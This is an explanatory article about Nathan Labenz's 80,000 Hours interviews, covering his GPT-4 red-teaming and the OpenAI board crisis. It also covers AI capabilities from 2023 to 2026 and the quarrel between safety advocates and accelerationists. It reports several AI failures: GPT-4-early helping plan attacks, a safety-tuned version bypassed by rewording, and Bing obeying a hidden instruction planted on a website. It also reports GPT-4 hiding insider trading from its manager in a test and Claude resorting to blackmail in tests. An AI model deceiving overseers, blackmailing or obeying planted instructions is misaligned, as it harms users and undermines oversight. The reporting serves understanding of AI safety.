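# Nathan Labenz's January 2024 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast and the split between AI safety and accelerationism

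## The interview, the GPT-4 red team and the two camps

On 24 January 2024 the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which runs long interviews about what its makers consider the world's most pressing problems, released episode #177 with Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host. Labenz surveyed what AI systems could do at the time, argued for fast adoption of specialised AI and caution about very general AI, and criticised the hostility between people who fear advanced AI and people who want to speed it up. The episode is the second half of a long conversation with the host, Rob Wiblin. The first half, episode #176, came out on 22 December 2023 and was mostly about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the two months in 2022 that Labenz spent testing its model GPT-4 before the public knew it existed.

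Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and then founded several technology companies. The latest, Waymark, uses AI to turn text into video advertisements. He was its chief executive until 2022. By then his focus on AI had displaced the rest of the job, and he had cancelled board meetings and invited the directors to his introductory AI course instead. A colleague took over the company and Labenz moved to research. In 2023 he began hosting The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast about AI, with Erik Torenberg. He calls himself an "AI scout", someone who tries to describe accurately what AI can do now without taking sides. He told 80,000 Hours that he had managed to follow the whole field until about early 2023, and that after that no single person could.

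The interview came out of a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and three directors left. On 22 November Labenz released a podcast about his time testing GPT-4, during which he had met one of the directors. Wiblin heard it, invited him on, and recorded the conversation on 27 November. It ran so long that he split it in two, and although episode #177 came out in January, it contains nothing Labenz learned after November 2023.

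### Testing GPT-4 before its release

A red team is a group that a developer asks to probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release. The practice comes from cybersecurity. The following account of OpenAI's red team is Labenz's own, and he gave three versions that do not fully match.

Late one evening in August 2022, OpenAI emailed Labenz access to a preview of an unnamed model, which he soon guessed was GPT-4. Waymark was a small customer with a record of useful feedback. Within two days he had told OpenAI that the model's importance could hardly be overstated. The staff he dealt with seemed less sure. One asked whether the model might be useful for office work, and Labenz answered that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. The employee replied that earlier models had also looked important inside the company but had not broken through. Labenz asked whether he could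 join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to the red team.

He dropped his other work and tested the model without pay for two months, about 80 hours a week. One of his methods was to re-enact his own past consultations with a doctor, a dentist or an immigration lawyer, playing himself, to compare the model's advice with advice whose outcome he knew. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, which The Cognitive Revolution released about two weeks after GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, he summed up the results as "human-level, but not human-like" intelligence. The model matched experts on routine work but made no original discoveries.

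He also tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. The model could hold only about 45 minutes of conversation in its working memory, so he set up a program, largely written by the model, that let it break a goal into parts and hand each part to a fresh copy. GPT-4 understood the scheme at once but made simple mistakes. When he asked whether Queen Elizabeth II, who had just died, was still alive, the program found relevant web pages, searched the headline for one exact phrase, did not find it, and concluded that she was alive. A checking step he had added approved the answer. Such mistakes were one reason he thought even the uncontrolled GPT-4 was too weak to escape human control. He gave more weight to tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that specialised in that question.

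The red team disappointed Labenz. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the written version of his November account, he said that it had about 30 people, that half of them were engaged, and that most had little skill in getting good results from a language model. Some reported no improvement over GPT-3, an earlier model, which Labenz blamed on their prompts. OpenAI gave the testers little guidance and told them not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. He got around the rule by asking the model benchmark questions one at a time. For a while he wrote about half of what appeared in the group's channel.

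Labenz was alarmed by how readily the model helped with harmful requests. OpenAI, which later named this version GPT-4-early, had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In this first version the score rewarded satisfying the user regardless of whether the request was decent or vicious, so the model helped with both kinds. It produced hateful text, assisted with planning attacks, and in one role-play proposed violence against real people by name. Other sources support this part of his account. OpenAI printed examples of GPT-4-early's harmful answers in its own technical report, and Tangermann, in *GPT-4 Was Deeply Racist Before OpenAI Muzzled It*, relayed similar reporting from Insider. In both episodes Labenz draws the lesson that making a model powerful and making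 it refuse harmful requests are separate pieces of engineering, and that a developer can finish the first without having got far with the second.

Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "-safety" version of the model and told testers to expect it to refuse every unsafe category of request. It refused a blunt request for help with mass violence, but complied when Labenz made a simple change to how he asked. Every similar attempt also worked. OpenAI's staff at first replied that they could not reproduce the failure.

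Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4, because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad and thought the harm it could do fell well short of catastrophe. He also warned that OpenAI did not have the model under control, and that without progress on safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether the company had set conditions for release, and what it would do if a stronger model proved just as hard to control. The staff were friendly but would not say. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the same red team, also thought such testing had to go further, as he said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

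### The board member and the removal

Labenz told the OpenAI team that he felt obliged to take the matter higher. He asked a few friends in AI safety research for advice, and they suggested OpenAI's board, since it included people chosen for their commitment to safe development. Labenz had been using GPT-4 for two months by the time one director agreed to talk. She had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong but had not tried it, and she said she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz urged her to use it herself and to look into the gap between its abilities and OpenAI's control over it.

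Soon afterwards, the people running the red team called him to a video meeting and removed him for talking to outsiders. A fellow tester he had consulted had reported him. The director then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would take the matter up internally. Labenz considered going to the press or to Congress but decided to wait.

Labenz changed his mind about the company while he waited. In late November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and when he ran his old tests on it he found the safeguards imperfect but far better than anything the red team had seen. He inferred that OpenAI was trying out its controls where mistakes would do less harm. In 2023 Altman spoke publicly of a worst case of "lights out for all of us". The company also promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI,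 and joined other developers in committing to outside testing of its most capable models. In August 2023 Labenz wrote to Wiblin that it was hard to imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI. His one remaining complaint was that a flagrantly criminal request he had reported in 2022, for help in tricking people out of personal information, worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, and a subtler wording still worked after that.

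Labenz's earliest account, from spring 2023, covers the uncontrolled model, his reports to OpenAI's leadership and his support for release. It leaves out the director and Labenz's removal; he said only that the programme "wound down". He later explained that no moment had seemed right for telling the rest, because it would have come across as an attack on OpenAI. He said he had kept quiet about the criminal request that GPT-4 went on granting partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. He therefore had something to lose by criticising the company, which affects how far a reader can trust his praise of it. He also warned that he had recalled the talk with the director so often that his memory of it might be "corrupted". The most striking part of the story rests on his recollection alone, and he first made it public a year after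 the event.

Labenz thought his complaint had at most "planted a seed", and he did not claim that it caused the firing. He offered it as one example of the board not hearing about something it needed to know. In his introduction to episode #176, Wiblin cautioned that nearly every party to the dispute insisted that no specific disagreement about safety was behind it, and that reporters who had looked into it agreed. He still thought it plausible that the board doubted whether the leadership was approaching its work with enough seriousness or integrity.

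Later evidence mostly favours that reading. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Two months later, the former director Helen Toner said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

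Toner repeated this under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. She said she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Her testimony fits well with a director having barely seen GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, though it cannot confirm the particular meeting Labenz described. She voted to remove Altman because of his resistance to oversight, complaints from two of his senior managers and doubts about his honesty (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*).

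Testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, blurs WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If she is right, at least one question about his candour concerned safety procedure. California Insider reported that Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew or whether Altman misled them.

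### Safety advocates and accelerationists

The firing intensified an existing quarrel between two loose groups. AI safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its development needs special precautions. Their best-known text is a single sentence, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Most heads of the leading AI companies signed it, so the camp includes much of the industry's leadership; Labenz named Meta's leaders as the main exception. Labenz himself worries because humans, once a new kind of creature with new abilities, came to dominate the earth rather quickly, and developers are now building something that may surpass human abilities without knowing how to control it. Some advocates also question the goal of building artificial general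 intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas. Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's board briefly installed in Altman's place, had argued that it is better seen as a pitfall on the road to progress than as the destination.

The other camp is e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", a loose online movement that wants AI and other technology to develop and spread quickly, with little or no regulation. Wiblin noticed after recording that neither he nor Labenz had defined the term. In the introduction to episode #177, he explained that it can mean a meme on Twitter, an attitude in favour of rolling technology out fast so that people benefit sooner, or a view that welcomes AI displacing humans because AI will be better than us, depending on whom you ask. Someone who holds the second view may share most of a safety advocate's values and disagree about the size of the risk, but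 someone who holds the third would welcome the outcome the advocate fears most. Later in the episode, Wiblin and Labenz discuss an essay from the accelerationist side, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

Labenz shares views with both camps. He opened his November account of the red team by praising self-driving cars and AI second opinions in medicine, called this his "accelerationist prayer", and asked Torenberg how well he had established his credentials. In the written version, Labenz described himself as "an adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser". He meant that he wanted to get existing AI into use as fast as possible, but hold off on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4 until researchers understand, and can control, the models they have.

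## What AI could do in late 2023, and the thresholds Labenz said to watch

Labenz wanted to spread existing AI widely and hold off on much larger models, a position that depends on knowing what existing AI can do. He thought most people did not know. Many believed that things AI could already do were still in the future, and Wiblin mentions in his introduction lawmakers who assume that something is decades away when it is already possible. A demonstration can correct this mistake in minutes, while a forecast rarely does because nobody can check it for years. Someone who is unworried because they think AI cannot pursue a task by itself has to reconsider after seeing a program do so, even clumsily. Labenz said that with an accurate view of the present, people would have "a healthier respect and even a little fear" of the future. He also thought they were missing benefits. In Detroit, where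 he lives, AI could read the city's backlog of case files and flag the benefits that residents probably qualify for.

Wiblin said that a person can correctly describe GPT-4 as capable at worst of "misdemeanours" and still wrongly conclude that AI is nothing to worry about, because that ignores how fast the models are improving. Labenz agreed, and said he did not mean scouting to replace forecasting. Wiblin's point does limit what a scout can offer, since an accurate picture of a single month does not show how fast AI is improving.

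Since nobody could follow the whole field anymore, Labenz wanted other people to scout too. He advised them to try new models on questions they could already answer, because someone who knows no chemistry cannot judge a model's chemistry answers.

### Robots and doctors

Most of Labenz's examples from late 2023 showed general models doing routine expert work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had connected GPT-4 to a chemical database and laboratory equipment, and it could make aspirin on request but could not suggest a good idea for a new cancer drug. Labenz knew of very few cases in which GPT-4 had outdone human experts, and the one he described at length came from robotics.

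Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A reward function is code that scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the function gives points only for complete success, an untrained robot never earns any and has nothing to learn from. Experts therefore write functions that give partial credit, such as points for moving a hand closer to an object, and adjust them until the robot learns.

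*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave that job to GPT-4. Given the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and software trained a simulated robot with each. GPT-4 then received statistics on how the best one had done and wrote 16 more. The researchers ran five such rounds on each of 29 tasks, which involved 10 kinds of robot. GPT-4's functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised score. When the training was split into stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

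Labenz had long said that general models had no "eureka moments", but after this paper he changed that to "precious few". The result is a little less like a flash of insight than the title implies, because GPT-4 could guess 80 times and the best guess was chosen using a simulator. Still, this method of guessing and scoring turned out to matter. In *Success without Dignity?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded in February 2026, Labenz similarly said that AI had progressed quickly in mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easy to score, so reinforcement learning works well there.

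His medical examples need more correction. In one of them, *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reported two tests of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The first used 934 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz that readers answer online. GPT-4V got 61% right and the readers 49%. The model led at every level of difficulty and for every skin tone, and it tied with the readers on radiology images. The second test used 69 clinicopathological conferences, which are long written cases that doctors use for teaching. GPT-4V's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases when it had only the text, and in 58% when the researchers added the images.

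Labenz conflated the two tests, describing the image cases as if they came from the conferences. He did not mention the drop from 80% to 58%, although he said later in the interview that images sometimes made results worse. The human scores also came from people who chose to take an online quiz, so they are weak evidence of how doctors perform when treating patients. The study therefore only modestly supports his conclusion that "the AI doctor is not far off".

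He also said that Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, took in X-rays, tissue slides and genetic data, and that doctors preferred its answers to other doctors' on eight of nine measures. This description combined two Google systems. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested Med-PaLM 2 on text and reported the eight-of-nine result, which came from 1,066 questions of the kind that patients ask. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) presented Med-PaLM M, the model that handled images and genetic data. When clinicians compared Med-PaLM M's chest X-ray reports with those of radiologists, they preferred the model's in at most 40.5% of cases.

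By 2026 Labenz had better grounds for the general claim, though they came from personal experience. His son was being treated for cancer, and after months of checking the hospital's decisions against the latest models, he judged the models to be "absolutely on the level of the attending physicians".

### The thresholds

Labenz saw AI progress as models crossing many small thresholds, because in practice a model either can or cannot do a given job. He named a few large thresholds that he wanted people to notice as soon as a model crossed them.

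One threshold was deceiving the user, which GPT-4 never did in Labenz's two months of testing. He had heard of recent examples from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, but had not yet studied them. In Apollo's best-known experiment, GPT-4 played a stock trader, traded on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, recorded about a year later, Labenz said that deceptive behaviour was now appearing and that the old worries about it seemed well founded. By February 2026 he could point to tests in which Anthropic's model, Claude, had resorted to blackmail.

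Another threshold was original discovery. In 2023 Labenz credited narrow systems with some original discoveries. AlphaGo had played a Go move that astonished experts, and AlphaFold predicted protein shapes far better than any person could. General models had done almost nothing comparable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, from autumn 2025, he said that GPT-4 had never, to his knowledge, discovered anything new, but that the latest models were starting to. He expected everyone to see their contributions to science clearly by 2027 or 2028.

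One of his main examples was Google's AI co-scientist, a system that divides scientific work into steps, such as proposing hypotheses, judging them and designing experiments, and uses Google's Gemini model for each. Google gave it a virology problem that had puzzled scientists for years, and it proposed the answer that researchers had recently confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published. The system could not run the experiment itself, so the proof still came from people. By February 2026, Labenz could also cite unsolved problems in mathematics that AI had begun to solve.

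Labenz also watched for situational awareness, where a model knows that it is an AI, how its developers trained it and what situation it is in, and for models with consistent goals of their own. He had seen neither in 2023, when language models seemed to him to "just do what we tell them".

About a year later he still doubted a model would have the awareness to hide a wish for power until it was strong enough to act on it. Models in tests seemed gullible to him and took the bait. His view of models' goals shifted more, and by February 2026 he thought some models had formed something like an identity and that Claude seemed to want to be good "in a meaningful way". This is weak evidence of goals, because a model that had only learned to act like a good character would look the same from outside.

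The last threshold was long autonomous work, meaning how large a goal an AI can break into steps and complete despite setbacks. Labenz expected gradual improvement here, because GPT-4 could already do all of this, though badly. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, had proposed asking whether an AI could make a million dollars online, but Labenz would have chosen a lower threshold.

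METR, which tests what AI systems can do by themselves, now measures this ability as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By autumn 2025 Labenz reported that it had passed two hours and was still above the trend line. In February 2026 he described the curve as "going vertical" and said METR was struggling to find tasks long enough to test the newest models. These are mostly software tasks, so the figure is a weaker guide to jobs where success is hard to score.

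### Would vision make web agents work?

Labenz's one forecast in this area that is specific enough to check was that GPT-4's new ability to process images would dramatically improve web agents, which are programs that use websites on a person's behalf. In 2023 these agents often got stuck. Without image processing, an agent had to read a page's underlying code, which had become so bloated that filling GPT-4's memory with it cost more than a dollar, too much for one mouse click. A screenshot cost a twelfth of a cent and showed the page as people are meant to see it.

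Researchers tested the idea within two months. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng et al., 2024) found that GPT-4V could complete 51.1% of tasks on live websites if a person turned its written plans into clicks. It did much worse when it had to find the right button itself, and the best method tested used the page's code as well as its picture. Labenz was right that vision would help, but he had not foreseen this obstacle, and dependable agents took longer. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, which worked from screenshots. The model behind it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people score about 72%. By autumn 2025 Labenz was describing a programming agent that wrote an app, opened it in a browser, looked at it and tested whether it worked.

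### Weak models and weak control

In November 2023 Labenz did not think AI was very dangerous. He thought someone with GPT-4 and unlimited credit who set out to do as much harm as possible would not achieve much. A language model might help someone make a biological weapon, but only if they were already clever enough to work out several difficult steps. Models did not seem capable of major cyberattacks or of surviving by themselves on the internet. He expected most of these capabilities from the next generation.

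Labenz treated the models' bad behaviour as an early sign of whether developers' control was keeping pace with their models' abilities. A weak model that helps a criminal despite its training does little damage, but if developers cannot fix the problem while models are weak, they may still have it when models are strong. In 2023, Labenz thought abilities were improving faster than control.

Claude's blackmail is the kind of failure he was watching for. But by 2026 he thought the best methods for making models behave as intended were working better than he had expected, and he did not think control had simply got worse as models improved. Developers still spent far more on making models powerful than on making them safe. Situational awareness, one of the thresholds on his list, could also make his indicator less reliable, because a model that recognises a test could behave better in it than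 it does elsewhere.

Labenz expected more ordinary harms from existing models. He thought any message from a stranger might soon come from an AI trying to extract information, and he was puzzled that criminals had been so slow to try this. The best explanation he had heard was that anyone skilled enough to build such a scam could get a well-paid job instead.

He also worried about polluted information. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, had hidden an instruction in white text on his website for AI agents to tell users about his good looks and superior intelligence, and Microsoft's Bing did so. Labenz may have spread some polluted information himself. He guessed on Twitter that GPT-3.5 had 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Months later, a Microsoft paper listed that figure. The researchers then withdrew it, saying they had taken the number from a *Forbes*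 article, and Labenz could not rule out that *Forbes* had got it from him.

As a parent, he was more troubled by artificial friends. He had interviewed the head of Replika, a companion app, and learned that lonely people were growing attached to even its very simple early versions. He thought better models would compete with human relationships even for people who were not especially lonely. Replika also sent users notifications inviting them to chat, while ChatGPT only responded to questions. He advised parents to give their children ChatGPT but hold off on virtual friends. He did not think such apps threatened humanity's survival, and he could imagine good ones, such as an AI coach in a group of friends who exercise together.

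### Labenz on pace and risk, 2024 to 2026

Labenz's expectations about the pace of AI progress have stayed fairly steady. In the late 2024 AMA, he predicted "meaningfully superintelligent" AI by 2030, perhaps with odd weaknesses. In 2025 many people began to doubt such dates. The writer Cal Newport argued that progress had stalled and that GPT-5, released that August, was not much better than GPT-4. Labenz responded to him on the podcast of a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

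Labenz argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months older and had forgotten what GPT-4 was like. At its launch, GPT-4 could take in about 15 pages of text and struggled with high-school mathematics. By 2025, models could reason over dozens of papers at once and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A fault on GPT-5's launch day had also sent every question to the weaker of its two main models. Labenz also disagreed that making models bigger had stopped working. On a test of obscure facts, the very large GPT-4.5 scored about 65%, compared with 50% for OpenAI's o3 models. He thought companies had invested in reasoning because it gave faster returns. He still expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, a range he took from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

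In an episode recorded in January 2026, Wiblin said that forecasters' AI timelines had shortened in early 2025, then grown longer than before in the second half of the year. Labenz did not follow that later shift. In 2025 he had pointed to FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test on which the top score had risen from 2% to about 25% in roughly a year. In February 2026 he said that AI better than the vast majority of people at nearly all cognitive work was clearly on the horizon. He added that someone who did not expect human-level AI until 2035 now counted as a sceptic, whereas five years earlier that date had seemed aggressive. He was puzzled that well-informed people still disagreed as much as ever about what would follow.

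His estimate of the risk has hardly moved either. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 90% in 2024, again at the end of that year, and again in 2026. That range is so wide that almost no event could show it to be wrong, so his reasons are more informative. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, an interview from 2024, he leaned towards the lower end. His first reason was that models understood human values far better than early writers on AI risk had led him to expect. He had tried to set Claude 3's values against each other by asking it to disable a server that Myanmar's military junta was using to persecute people. Claude refused, even though it admitted that it could not fully defend its refusal. He also took comfort from research into models' inner workings and from the enormous resources that a frontier model requires,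 which make it unlikely that someone will build a superintelligence in a basement.

By February 2026 Labenz was slightly more optimistic and trusted Claude with his email more than he would a newly hired assistant. His interviewers objected that understanding values is different from pursuing them, and that reinforcement learning was now producing the goal-driven agents that early writers had feared. Labenz called this "a pretty good argument" but replied that no single AI seemed likely to pull far ahead of the rest, so many systems of similar strength could monitor one another, with other safeguards added. He conceded that the AIs might reach a balance among themselves that left no place for humans, and he knew of no single method that would reliably work.

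By then he worried most about AI doing AI research, with each generation building the next faster than people could supervise. He still hoped that progress would pause at a level that was useful but controllable. In 2024 he thought GPT-4 had just reached that level and that developers could safely scale up about once more. In 2026 he described the "sweet spot" as an AI that could do as much work in a day as a person does in a month or a quarter, for a few hundred dollars.

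## The quarrel between safety advocates and accelerationists

Labenz could side with both camps because he distinguished AI that does one job from AI that can do almost any job. A self-driving car, he told 80,000 Hours, "can only do one thing" and will not "start doing science one day by surprise". Human drivers already kill many people more or less at random, so a self-driving car that sometimes hurts someone can still be a clear improvement. He called a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal "a whole different kind of animal". Nobody can list in advance what such a system might do, and it could escape its makers' control.

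His evidence on cars came from a study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and its insurer, Swiss Re. He read out the results in the November 2023 podcast that 80,000 Hours replayed in episode #176. The study counted liability claims, which people file against whoever they hold responsible for injury or damage. Waymo's cars drove 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had no injury claims. Human drivers in the same areas had 1.11 per million miles, which would mean about four over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, and claims arise independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 1.5%. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 76% lower than that of human drivers, at 0.78 per million miles against 3.26.

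The study also covered 35 million miles of testing and again found fewer claims of both kinds, but a specialist sat behind the wheel, so the result reflects the car and the specialist together. Waymo had an obvious interest in the outcome, and 3.8 million miles is too few to compare deaths. Labenz was also unsure how often staff had intervened.

Labenz had tried a self-driving Tesla on an eight-hour trip in a friend's car. It drove well by day and by night but handed control back to him in a thunderstorm. He pointed out that such handovers complicate the safety figures, because the person drives in the worst conditions. He still wanted self-driving cars on the road sooner, and he wanted cities to help by trimming the trees that hide stop signs. He expected China to do that before the United States.

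The distinction is harder to apply to medicine. GPT-4V is a general model, yet Labenz wanted patients to have it for second opinions immediately. One researcher who had tested it wanted studies of doctors and AI working together, and warned that the model missed obvious diagnoses. Labenz answered that a patient can question a diagnosis and discuss it with a doctor, and that people without a doctor would be better off with the model than with nothing. These reasons conflict, because someone without a doctor lacks the check that makes the model's mistakes tolerable.

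Labenz accepted GPT-4V as a doctor even though it is not a narrow system. The early GPT-4 that gave him good medical advice also helped him plan attacks. He accepted the model because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe and because a person still decided on the treatment, but either condition could stop holding as models improve and people come to rely on them. His position therefore depends on how capable and independent a system is, and building it for one task is a reliable way to limit both. A narrow system can still do harm when used carelessly, and Labenz was angry at police who had arrested people on a face-recognition match alone.

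He has remained interested in limited systems. In The Cognitive Revolution's *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, he discussed self-driving cars again. He also discussed Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of getting the benefits of general AI from many systems with bounded tasks.

### Why the debate got worse

Wiblin and Labenz both thought the online argument about AI had turned nasty within months. In his first Twitter thread, in January 2023, Labenz replied to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had called the field toxic. Labenz wrote that he saw researchers and enthusiasts sharing discoveries and cheering each other on. By November he no longer felt quite that way. Wiblin had casually agreed to attend an e/acc gathering in London, and two weeks later the decision felt like a political statement.

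Labenz's tentative explanation was that governments had become interested in AI. Congress had held hearings, AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and President Biden had signed an executive order that consisted mostly of reporting requirements. He thought that once regulation became a real possibility, people fell back on the habits of party politics. Fortune (2024) described AI policy as a "proxy battle" over wider anxieties about technology. Some participants feared extinction, others worried about jobs and copyright, and policymakers wanted to make up for failing to regulate social media, so people arguing about the same proposal may have had different concerns.

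Wiblin put more of the blame on Twitter. Likes and retweets reward quips that mock opponents, and people who find this unpleasant leave, so those who remain mind it less. He had found strident posters much more reasonable on the phone or by email. Labenz mostly agreed, though he had also received plenty of abuse on Facebook during the 2016 election, some of it from relatives.

Twitter's incentives alone cannot explain the change, because Twitter already had likes and retweets in January, when Labenz was enjoying it. An influx of newcomers fits the timing better. Labenz described a wave of people selling AI courses who took extreme positions to get noticed. In a post that millions saw, one had boasted of using AI-written articles to steal a competitor's web traffic.

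Safety advocates contributed to the quarrel too. Labenz objected to statements such as "Sam Altman is a mass murderer" as far too inflammatory, especially about people he did not think were bad actors. But he thought a movement might need someone to raise the alarm, and he said the writer Erik Hoel had made the best case for doing so.

Hoel had argued for alarm in *I am Bing, and I am evil* (The Intrinsic Perspective, February 2023), after Microsoft released a chatbot that told a user to obey it. He thought people could not deal with a threat to the whole species without getting worked up about it, and that safety advocates' polite requests for AI companies to be careful had worked about as well as asking Exxon to stop drilling. He argued that someone who understood the danger of climate change in 1970 would have been right to start campaigning without a complete plan, and he wanted AI safety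 advocates to copy climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He added that violence is immoral and always backfires.

This justifies frightening people about a technology better than it justifies calling a person a murderer, although Hoel came close to doing that when he wrote that if Altman gets it wrong, "you and everyone you know dies". Wiblin objected on practical grounds that, while shocking language can get the attention of people who have never thought about AI, most aggressive posts reach only followers who already care, and who end up shouting at each other.

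In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to the post's reach and a more receptive political climate. This suggests Hoel was right that alarm can reach the public, but gives little reason to think the post succeeded because of stronger language.

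A warning can also be blunt without being insulting. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that mild proposals, such as a bill asking for annual reports, can look suspicious when they come from people who expect AI to kill everyone. It also describes a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, and was surprised by the endorsements a book about the danger was attracting.

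Labenz thought accelerationists also saw themselves as raising an alarm. They feared that society would reject AI as it had largely rejected nuclear power, and he agreed that this would be a great loss. He called the result a "Moloch problem", meaning a situation in which each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. He had no solution beyond being earnest. He compared the two camps to people who respond to an alien landing by calling each other enemies before finding out what the aliens want.

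### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, was Labenz's main example of hostility from the accelerationist side. He said he agreed with 80 or even 90% of it, but complained that Andreessen had used the term "the enemy" and "just listed out a bunch of people".

Labenz was wrong about what the essay lists in its section called "The Enemy". Andreessen begins the section by saying that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", then names several, including stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and the precautionary principle. The only list of people is at the end of the essay, where he names more than 50 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, from Ada Lovelace to the anonymous e/acc account @BasedBeffJezos. Labenz may have been remembering the coverage. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation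 “Is a Form of Murder”* said that the essay listed "enemies", though it also quoted the line about bad ideas.

Some readers would still have recognized their own jobs in Andreessen's description of a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has lasted six decades. The names he gives it include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He attributes the views of people "captured" by such ideas to resentment and bitterness, which hardly allows for someone who has looked at the evidence and concluded that AI is dangerous.

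Andreessen also writes in the essay that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Labenz and Wiblin apply a milder version of this reasoning to driverless cars. If the cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. Wiblin complained that the public notices the one person a driverless car kills but not the ten it may have saved.

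For cars, someone can count the crashes on both sides. Andreessen applies the argument to AI as a whole, which he calls "a universal problem solver", but there is no comparable record for a system more capable than any yet built. He also leaves out the possibility that the same system could kill people. Labenz distinguishes between narrow and general systems to address this difference between cars and AI as a whole, and the distinction accounts for much of the 10 or 20% of Andreessen's essay that Labenz could not accept.

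### The Responsible AI commitments

The incident that most baffled Labenz began on 14 November 2023, when a nonprofit called Responsible Innovation Labs launched voluntary commitments for technology investors and start-ups. Its co-founder Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, announced them in San Francisco with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Axios (2023) counted 35 investors among the signatories, while PYMNTS (2023) reported more than 40 venture firms.

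There were five commitments:

1. to adopt responsible AI as a principle and set up internal oversight of it;
2. to be open about AI systems, and keep records of them, to an "appropriate" degree;
3. to estimate in advance what good and harm a product might do;
4. to audit and test products for safety;
5. to collect feedback and keep improving.

Labenz thought the commitments were so mild that they should have gone almost unnoticed. Nobody had to sign, and each signatory could decide what counted as "appropriate". Taneja himself had warned that regulation could slow innovation. But founders cancelled meetings with the firms that had signed, and others told start-ups never to take money from those firms. Labenz said that people from Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also reacted with hostility. PYMNTS quoted none of them, so that detail rests on his account.

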